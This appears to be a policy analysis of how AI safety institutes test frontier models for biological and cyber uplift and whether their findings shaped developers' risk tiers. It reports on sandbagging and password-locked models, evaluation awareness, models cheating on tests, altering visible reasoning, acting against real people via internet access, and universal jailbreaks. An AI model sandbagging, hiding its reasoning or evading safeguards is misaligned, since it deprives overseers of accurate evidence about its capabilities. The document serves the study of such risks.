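UK AISI has also measured uplift at this stage. In its study, non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus, some using leading models and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). That is a large effect, but the ratio of the two groups' success rates would be smaller than 4.7. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. If half the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the model group would have.

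Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also found substantial uplift for novices on biology tasks done at a computer. Together these results make it fairly clear that a model can help a beginner produce a better plan, but they don't show whether the beginner could carry it out.

### Beginners at the bench

UK AISI has run its own laboratory studies with novices but has published little about them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates or results for a comparison group, so readers can't calculate uplift. The link between use and success is also ambiguous, because more motivated or more able participants may have both used the model more and done better in the lab.

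UK AISI has been more open about cyber uplift. It commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a randomised trial with 157 participants. RAND described the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from outside government. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in summer 2025. Earlier published studies of hands-on laboratory work were short or had ten or fewer participants.

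The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

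The researchers decided before the trial began that the main outcome would be completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Other measures slightly favoured the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but one such result among several comparisons is weak evidence. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

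Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to a language model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it is possible that access has no effect or even moderately reduces success. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which is another reason for caution. The upper limit may be the most useful result, since an average effect much larger than 2.6 times looks unlikely for these models and users.

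### How high scores and a null result can both be true

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with a model, but the actual rates were far lower in both groups. At the internet group's actual rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore doesn't rule out that the models helped, but it is evidence against the large effect many experts expected.

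Question sets and trials also measure different things. A question set measures a model's answers to questions that experts wrote in technical language, while a trial measures what a novice achieves with the model, which depends partly on the questions the novice thinks to ask. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, suggest that novices using a model can do much worse than the model alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives an average of 22% for leading experts, 28% for novices using models, and 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. The novices may have used older models, which would account for part of the gap. But a person who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may well end up with a worse answer than the model would have given alone.

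In the laboratory, many participants struggled to make full use of the models. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, which contrasts with UK AISI's unpublished results. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of the difficulty was probably that the work required tacit knowledge, which people acquire by watching and doing.

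*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The reanalysis found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. This matters when applying the trial to newer models, because a better model can give better advice but won't by itself improve users' practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, but it would take another trial to find out whether better advice leads to more finished experiments.

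Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn more generally against counting on inexperience to stop attackers. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a model, which surprised the researchers. But very few participants completed the full sequence, which suggests that inexperience is still a barrier. How much protection it gives probably depends on the weapon an attacker has in mind.

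### What a laboratory trial leaves out

Even a larger trial would not measure real-world harm. Participants in the Hong trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the tasks into a single project, as a real attacker would. But a real attacker might also have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and a newer model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

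The trial also tested only beginners, and a model that adds little for a student might still help a team of trained scientists a lot. In METR's account, a co-author of the trial argues that testing this will be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define. Skilled users could also turn to specialised biological AI tools, which some developers keep partly secret to limit misuse. UK AISI has started to examine whether that secrecy works. Its *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether general coding agents can re-create such tools from limited public information.

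Trials are also hard to use in release decisions because they take so long. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A team of four spent more than a year preparing the Hong trial, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Money is less of an obstacle. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. It suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can repeat for every model. AI institutes could run these trials. The plan makes sense for closed models, because developers can strengthen the safeguards after a bad result, but it works much less well for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

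Different research teams also need to run their trials in comparable ways. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft that CAISSI published on 24 November 2026, covers this need ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The public can comment until 22 February 2027. The draft follows the centre's earlier one on automated benchmarks, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* describes.

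Common methods would make studies easier to compare. UK AISI reports odds for a written plan, while Hong and colleagues report success rates for physical work, so their figures are not directly comparable. Researchers also have to decide how much training participants receive, whether partial progress counts, and how many people they need when most will fail. Each of these choices can change the apparent uplift even if the model stays the same.

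### What governments can add

Private researchers have produced much of this evidence. A government institute's clearest advantage over them is access to classified information about threats. Intelligence agencies may know who is seeking a weapon, what skills those people have and where earlier attempts failed, which can help testers decide which step to examine. If attackers have usually failed at one stage, a model's help with that stage matters much more than a high average score across biology. Outside researchers have to infer the difficult stages from published history and their own experience.

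Officials can also use experts with security clearance to judge answers that would be dangerous to circulate. A reviewer without clearance can often tell whether a protocol is scientifically sound, but may not know whether it solves a problem that has held back real weapons programmes. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which also helps keep the questions out of training data.

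Public trials have to use relatively safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. A government laboratory could get closer to the real threat by testing selected steps under stricter containment. It would still have good reasons not to make a complete weapon to check a model's advice, so part of the final judgement would remain an inference.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the British government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon and to speed up medical research.

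The division of labour was different for DualChem, where Scale built the test but the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's head of policy said officials must interpret the results and make the policy decisions. A government can therefore direct research towards the threats that worry it most without explaining why. This is useful for security, but outsiders cannot easily assess the choice of test, and a developer that disagrees with a classified judgement may be unable to see the evidence for it.

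## How far can a test result support a risk tier?

If a model breaks into a test network, its testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it didn't succeed with the tools, instructions, time and computing budget they gave it. A developer that puts a model in a lower risk tier is usually claiming that the model can't do something, and a failed attempt is weak evidence for that claim.

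Successful runs can mislead too. UK AISI has caught models cheating in its cyber tests, and a configuration mistake made the Zero Energy range easier than its designers intended. Testers have a good chance of finding such errors by reading the transcript of a successful run, but the transcript of a failed run doesn't show what the model would have done under better conditions.

### What ten attempts can show

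UK AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task. That can be enough to show that a capability exists, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about how often the model would succeed. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. A model with a true success rate of 31% would fail all ten attempts about one time in forty, so ten failures rule out only success rates above about 31%.

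| Successes in ten attempts | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |
| 10 | 69% to 100% |

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten, but with so few attempts, this gap is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is more capable. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The p-value is the same for Mythos Preview's own rise from three completions to six between its two checkpoints. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that UK AISI cautions against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of capability.

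This is a serious problem for a threshold set at a fixed success rate. Suppose a policy puts a model in the upper tier if it can complete a range at least half the time, and testers apply it by running ten attempts and requiring at least five successes. They would wrongly place a model with a true success rate of 40% in the upper tier 37% of the time, and wrongly leave out a more dangerous model with a true rate of 60% 17% of the time.

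A threshold based only on whether a model can do something is easier to apply, since one genuine success shows that it can. But ten failures don't show that it can't, because a model with a 10% success rate would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%, testers would need 59 attempts without a success. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per run on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $25,000, which a government can easily afford.

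Even a low success rate matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, twenty independent attempts give a 77% chance of at least one success. Defenders might notice the first few failures, so the actual risk depends partly on whether anyone is monitoring for them.

Extra runs also reduce only the uncertainty about how a model performs on the tasks tested. When UK AISI averages scores over a suite of tasks, it calculates the margin of error from how much the results differ between tasks, which gives some idea of how the model would do on similar tasks outside the suite. It can't make that estimate from a single range. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would show precisely how often a model can take over that one simulated company, but another company might be quite different. UK AISI has acknowledged that the samples in its work on computing budgets were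 large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

### Computing budgets and testers' effort

The intervals above account for chance variation, but not for the possibility that testers stopped too early. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a model's performance as a curve that rises with the number of tokens the model is allowed to use. If the curve is still rising when testers stop, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

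The token limit can greatly affect a test result. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's short cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the estimated 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. A policy with an eight-hour threshold would therefore put the same model in different tiers depending on the token limit, which the policy might not mention.

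McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied the same problem more widely, testing up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks, mostly with ten to a thousand times the usual computing budget. Models could also revise and resubmit their answers. In the cyber tests, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded, which seems fair because a hacker usually finds out whether an attack worked. Newer models generally gained more from the larger budgets, so a limit that was adequate for last year's models may badly understate what this year's models can do. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so even their high scores are lower bounds.

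More computing doesn't always improve results. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. In a 2025 joint exercise, institutes found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes on cyber tasks, although they used weaker models than today's. A failure is more informative once extra computing has stopped making a difference, and UK AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which this happens. Even then, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, results may have stopped improving because of a time limit or badly managed memory, not because the model has reached the limit of its ability.

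Testers' time is another constraint. Two weeks of scaffold improvements at UK AISI raised one model's cyber score by nearly ten points, which is the best public indication of what a short testing window might miss. An institute with a few days to examine a whole model would have to skip most such work. Long tests make this worse. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a team with one week could finish only three typical runs in sequence and would have few chances to apply lessons from one run to the next.

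UK AISI says it often can't fine-tune a model, doesn't use the maximum computing budget and doesn't always build a custom scaffold. Its *Science of Evaluations* lists a structured protocol from July 2025 for elicitation experiments, which should at least make testers' effort more consistent. Customers, however, have no deadline for improving their own set-ups. On a public software engineering benchmark in late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised success rates by almost 40% over a minimal set-up, though the advantage later seemed to shrink. A model can therefore become more capable after release without any change to the model itself.

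Safety precautions can also make tests less realistic. UK AISI used to give models internet access in some cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and restricted internet access after models used it to act against real people. The restrictions seem justified, but a model that fails under them might have succeeded with an attacker's tools.

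### Models that know about the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, doesn't necessarily invalidate a capability test. Students usually try harder when they know they are taking an exam. The result is misleading only if the model has a reason to do badly, for example because it has learned that a dangerous score leads to restrictions. Evaluation awareness is more likely to distort tests of propensity, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is watching.

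By late 2025, UK AISI had searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It found no model that wrote about intending to sandbag, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. Newer models seem more aware that they are being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

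Models can sandbag when told to. UK AISI confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the leaders can do so subtly, and other researchers have shown that a model can do worse on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones. Whether models do this unprompted is less clear. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of sandbagging, but doesn't make clear whether the testers had asked for it. It also reports that Astra followed instructions to alter its visible reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A search of transcripts like UK AISI's depends on models writing down what they intend, so it would probably be a weaker check on Astra than it was on the models of 2025.

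UK AISI has also tested how well experts can catch a model that hides its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests unless they received a password. A second team tried ten methods to find out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, but none was reliable.

Reading transcripts and asking the models to confess achieved very little, because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate weaker models closely. Probes, small programs that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, worked better until the first team gave the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that set off false alarms.

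Further training was the most successful approach. In the second team's experiments, training a model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time. Models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so the method couldn't show which ones had been. That hardly matters for a risk tier, which depends on what the model can do. The larger obstacle is that institutes often don't have permission to train the models they test. Correct examples are also hard to produce for open-ended work such as a long cyber-attack.

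Sandbagging may have been harder to detect in the experiment than it would be in practice. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that a model with no password would have to work out for itself when to underperform, and that this reasoning might give it away. Still, an institute that can only send a model questions and read its replies currently has no dependable way to rule out sandbagging.

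### From the tested model to the released product

Even an accurate measurement doesn't determine a risk tier by itself. The developer may release a different version of the model, the simulated task may differ from what causing real harm involves, and the public may face safeguards that the testers had turned off.

Institutes usually test a checkpoint, a snapshot of a model that may still be in training. A later checkpoint can cross a threshold that the tested one didn't reach. For example, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier version had failed to complete. UK AISI also found that newer models, though better on average, did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Safeguards can also get worse. According to thezvi, OpenAI observed that its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get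 round a model's safeguards) and had changed which requests they would refuse. An assessment of GPT-6 Astra could not have revealed this, so institutes need to name the exact version they tested, and the developer needs to disclose what it has changed since.

The difference between a simulation and real harm is harder to measure. A range has no security team, and it also leaves out the factors that determine the damage, such as how many people would attempt the attack, which organisations they would target and how quickly the victims would recover. A model might complete a difficult range but cause little harm because few criminals want to carry out the attack it simulates, while a much weaker model could do more damage by making a common crime cheaper.

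A test run with safeguards off measures a version of the model that most customers will never use. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results don't reflect performance with safeguards on.

To judge the public version, testers also have to attack its safeguards. UK AISI's staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025, they had found one in every system they tested. The jailbroken models gave prohibited information almost as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards. This might suggest that safeguards make no difference and capability alone should determine the tier.

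Strong safeguards can stop people with little skill or patience, even if they only delay an expert. UK AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break through the older model's safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking through the newer model's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new method, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

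That comparison covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. Progress was much less even elsewhere, and some recent models could still be broken with simple, widely known methods. More capable models were hardly any better protected, and in data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into them. An institute therefore can't use a capability score to judge how well protected a model is, and has to test the safeguards separately.

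The same asymmetry applies to tests of safeguards. A jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search may only mean that the testers needed more time. A developer that cites strong safeguards to justify a wide release is therefore relying on a negative result, even if it admits that the model is dangerous without them. Open-weight models are simpler to judge because users can easily remove the safeguards, so tests without safeguards come close to measuring the released product.

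### Do the institutes agree with one another?

A classification would be easier to trust if two institutes tested the same model and got the same answer. The international network of institutes has published three joint exercises on this kind of problem. Their main purpose was to compare methods, so their scores provide little evidence about dangerous capability.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model. On school maths problems, the Singaporean team measured 89.9% accuracy, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to token limits and how their software extracted answers from the model's output. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

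The three teams also disagreed on a reading test. The American team scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the others had used basic instructions. This time there was no error to correct, and each team could defend its choices. A gap of almost ten points could easily put the same model on different sides of a threshold.

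When two institutes report different capability scores for the same model, the higher score is the better guide to what the model can do if it came from more thorough elicitation and the transcripts show no cheating. Averaging the two scores would understate the model's ability.

The next exercise, published in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says that Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise. In July 2025 the network published an exercise on agents, with the EU AI Office among the three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

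In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the members started the cyber tests from the same settings and varied them one at a time. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could still be solved another way, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

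Another part of the exercise tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, in nine languages. Two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages the automated judges were more lenient than the human reviewers. An institute that relied on such a judge could therefore overestimate a model's safety, however many runs it did.

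The exercises show that institutes can get different results from the same model for mundane reasons, and that sharing code helps explain the differences. They don't show whether two institutes would put the same frontier model in the same tier, because the cyber and maths tests used public benchmarks and models that are now well behind the leading ones.

The network has since moved towards common methods. NIST (2026) describes a preliminary consensus on automated tests, reached after a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, members completed their first guidance document, which covers how to make tests comparable and improve elicitation. Alongside this document, the French institute advised testers with limited resources to start with light tests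 and examine a model more closely if they see a signal. This is a sensible way to save time, but a light test that finds nothing is a poor reason to put a model in a lower tier.

### Is imperfect evidence better than a developer's word?

An institute's findings have these weaknesses, but the alternative is often a developer's claim that no outsider has checked. The developer's own tests can also be limited by small samples, tight budgets and evaluation awareness, and the developer has a commercial interest in the result.

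Independent testers find problems that need fixing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Their opinion article praises the institute, and a count of discoveries doesn't measure how many problems the testers missed. But each real vulnerability is useful evidence of a problem, even if the rest of the assessment was incomplete.

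An official can calculate how much a negative result should lower the estimated risk. Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous capability, which its developer denies. An institute's test detects the capability 70% of the time when it exists and never gives a false alarm. A positive result would therefore show that the denial was wrong, while a negative one would lower the chance that the model has the capability from 30% to about 11%. The negative result is considerably better evidence than an unchecked denial, but 11% may still be too high for an unrestricted release.

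If poor elicitation or sandbagging meant that the test would reveal the capability only 20% of the time, a failure would reduce the chance that the model has it from 30% to 26%, so the official would learn almost nothing. Nobody knows the detection rates for today's models. Institutes could estimate them by testing models in which colleagues had hidden a known ability, as UK AISI did in its sandbagging experiment, but the estimates would apply to real models only if real sandbagging worked in a similar way.

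Developers can also train the model, examine its internal activity and spend months on elicitation, so an honest developer's negative result may be stronger evidence than an institute's. An institute adds most when it clearly demonstrates a capability the developer said the model lacked, or when it has enough access to check that the developer really tried to elicit the capability.

The main danger is false reassurance, because people may trust a weak negative result from a government institute when they would have doubted the same result from a company. To guard against this, an institute would need to report how long it tested, which version of the model it used, how much computing it allowed, and whether the model was still improving when testing ended. Without those details, an official can't tell whether a negative result has reduced the risk to 11% or only to 26%.

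## Have institutes' findings changed how developers classify their own models?

There is little public evidence that an institute's findings have led a developer to change a model's risk tier. Developers have repaired safeguards after institutes bypassed them, and OpenAI has described some of those repairs in detail. But under their own policies, developers alone decide a model's tier.

### What the developers' policies allow

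OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, sets the High and Critical thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It has three tiers for most kinds of danger, and its top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

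Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which cover help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses Critical Capability Levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower Tracked Capability Levels for some significant but less severe dangers.

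| Developer | Who makes the final decision | What the company commits to on outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | It "may solicit and obtain input from external experts" |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | External parties run evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | It "may engage relevant external actors, including governments" |

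None of the three companies promises to obtain an institute's findings before choosing a tier, or to explain any disagreement with them, so the findings are advisory. OpenAI comes closest to treating them as one piece of evidence, because it lists "resource-intensive third party evaluations" among what it considers. But it then reaches "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave each item.

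OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This rule could still give an institute a lot of influence, because the institute wouldn't have to prove that a model belongs in the upper tier. One convincing success by the model on a hard test might be enough to make the lower tier difficult to defend.

Google DeepMind mostly describes information going from the company to the government. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company aims to share its test results and plans with the authorities, but by then it has already classified the model. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, is positive about the update overall but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement and having limited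 accountability to outsiders.

Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. If a rival model is just as capable and has few safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Even if an institute publishes a comparison of open and closed models as a warning, the comparison could therefore support a less restricted release.

Anthropic has the most developed arrangement for outside review, but it applies narrowly. The company must seek an external review of its Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers of its models, if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and publish their comments, which can include disagreement with the company's main claims, but the chief executive and the Responsible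 Scaling Officer still make the final decision.

An institute might make a good reviewer under these rules. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company, and it doesn't want teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. A publicly funded institute doesn't rely on AI companies for revenue, but it does need them to keep giving it access. Under another change, made in April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request a review and must approve the choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026).

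### How the policies score on independent checks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

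The governance criteria matter most here, because they cover who takes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the process. The median score on these was 20%, although a company that copied the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues also criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to predict what a company will do or to show later that it broke a promise.

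These scores rate written commitments, so a company could score badly and still cooperate closely with UK AISI, or score well and ignore its own policy. The benchmark is also demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. Still, the scores seem a fair measure of what an outsider could hold a company to.

All three policies have changed since the study. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and added the external reviews of its Risk Reports. It also separated what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it couldn't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Google DeepMind added a section on governance, which Frontier Risk found thin. OpenAI's new document has more detailed tiers, but its sentence on outside experts begins with "We may". The study's percentages are therefore out of date, but its complaint about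 discretionary language still applies.

OpenAI is likely to make more changes. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework and that it intended to involve external organisations. It did not say whether those would include government institutes, or whether they would have any part in choosing a tier.

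### The joint tests of 2024

To show that an institute influenced a classification, a developer or institute would have to document a change that resulted from a finding. A system card's statement that an institute tested the model shows only that the test took place.

The first two public cases do not show that an institute's findings changed a developer's classification. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. They tested both models on biology, hacking and software development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, which publicly known jailbreaks defeated in most of the American institute's attempts. On a set of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, ten percentage points more than the best model the American institute compared it with.

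Neither result changed the developer's classification of its model. Anthropic kept Claude at AI Safety Level 2, the level it already used for its models, and OpenAI gave o1 the same overall "medium" rating as the preview version. The unchanged ratings don't show that the companies ignored the institutes, because under the policies of the time, a model could improve at hacking and have weak safeguards without reaching a higher level. The institutes also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether either model was safe to release.

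The institutes tested the models before release but published the reports afterwards, so outsiders couldn't tell whether either company had privately made changes between the test and the launch.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

The clearest documented influence of institutes' findings was on safeguards, in 2025. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated it as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI took the same approach to GPT-5 in August.

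In September 2025, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had attacked the biological safeguards of both systems and submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training for its classifiers. It also reported that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the agent could take over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

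This is much better evidence than a mention in a system card, because OpenAI named the problem, the institute that found it and the response. It also shows that a tier can affect what an institute does. OpenAI's High classification required strong biological safeguards, which UK AISI then helped to test. The tests gave OpenAI reasons to improve the safeguards but not to revisit the tier, which it had already set cautiously.

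The American centre had early access to ChatGPT agent but found the flaws in the released product, which is some evidence against the idea that institutes mainly catch problems before launch. A late discovery is still useful for a service that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can fix the flaw for everyone at once, but it would be far less useful for an open-weight model.

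### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. Later that month, UK AISI published its cyber test results for the model, including the first full completions of its simulated company network. The results supported Anthropic's caution, but Anthropic had already announced the restriction.

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking, so a model also couldn't change tier on the basis of cyber results, even if it finished every range that UK AISI has built. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview, and its policy allows precautions that the thresholds don't require.

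An institute's finding can affect deployment even if the model's tier stays the same, because a developer can limit access, delay a launch or add monitoring without reclassifying the model. But when a developer acts outside its tiers, outsiders have no stated rule to compare the decision with, which makes it even harder to work out what part an institute played.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on Astra is the most important case because it was the first time the company had placed a model at the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It presented government testing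 as a later step, saying that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test the model.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the classification. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

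This seems good evidence for the Critical tier, but as far as OpenAI's statement shows, none of it came from an institute. Some outside support came from Irregular, the private tester, which reported that Astra had found a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database and written an attack that ran code on the server.

UK AISI's main public results on Astra came after OpenAI had classified the model as Critical. They couldn't have raised the tier, because Critical is OpenAI's highest, but they could cast doubt on the claim that the model was safe enough to release. In a test OpenAI designed with tempting but forbidden targets, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. In UK AISI's supply-chain simulation, however, Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol did.

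The two tests used different scenarios, so OpenAI's result isn't necessarily wrong. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have been too confident in Astra's restraint. OpenAI did add its caution about alignment tests to the system card that month, but it didn't attribute this or any other September revision to an institute in its change log.

The public record shows that OpenAI reached and justified the Critical classification without citing government testers. Those testers may still have influenced the decision, since UK AISI may have given OpenAI results in private before the launch, and the US government carried out its own review.

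### Claude Opus 5.5

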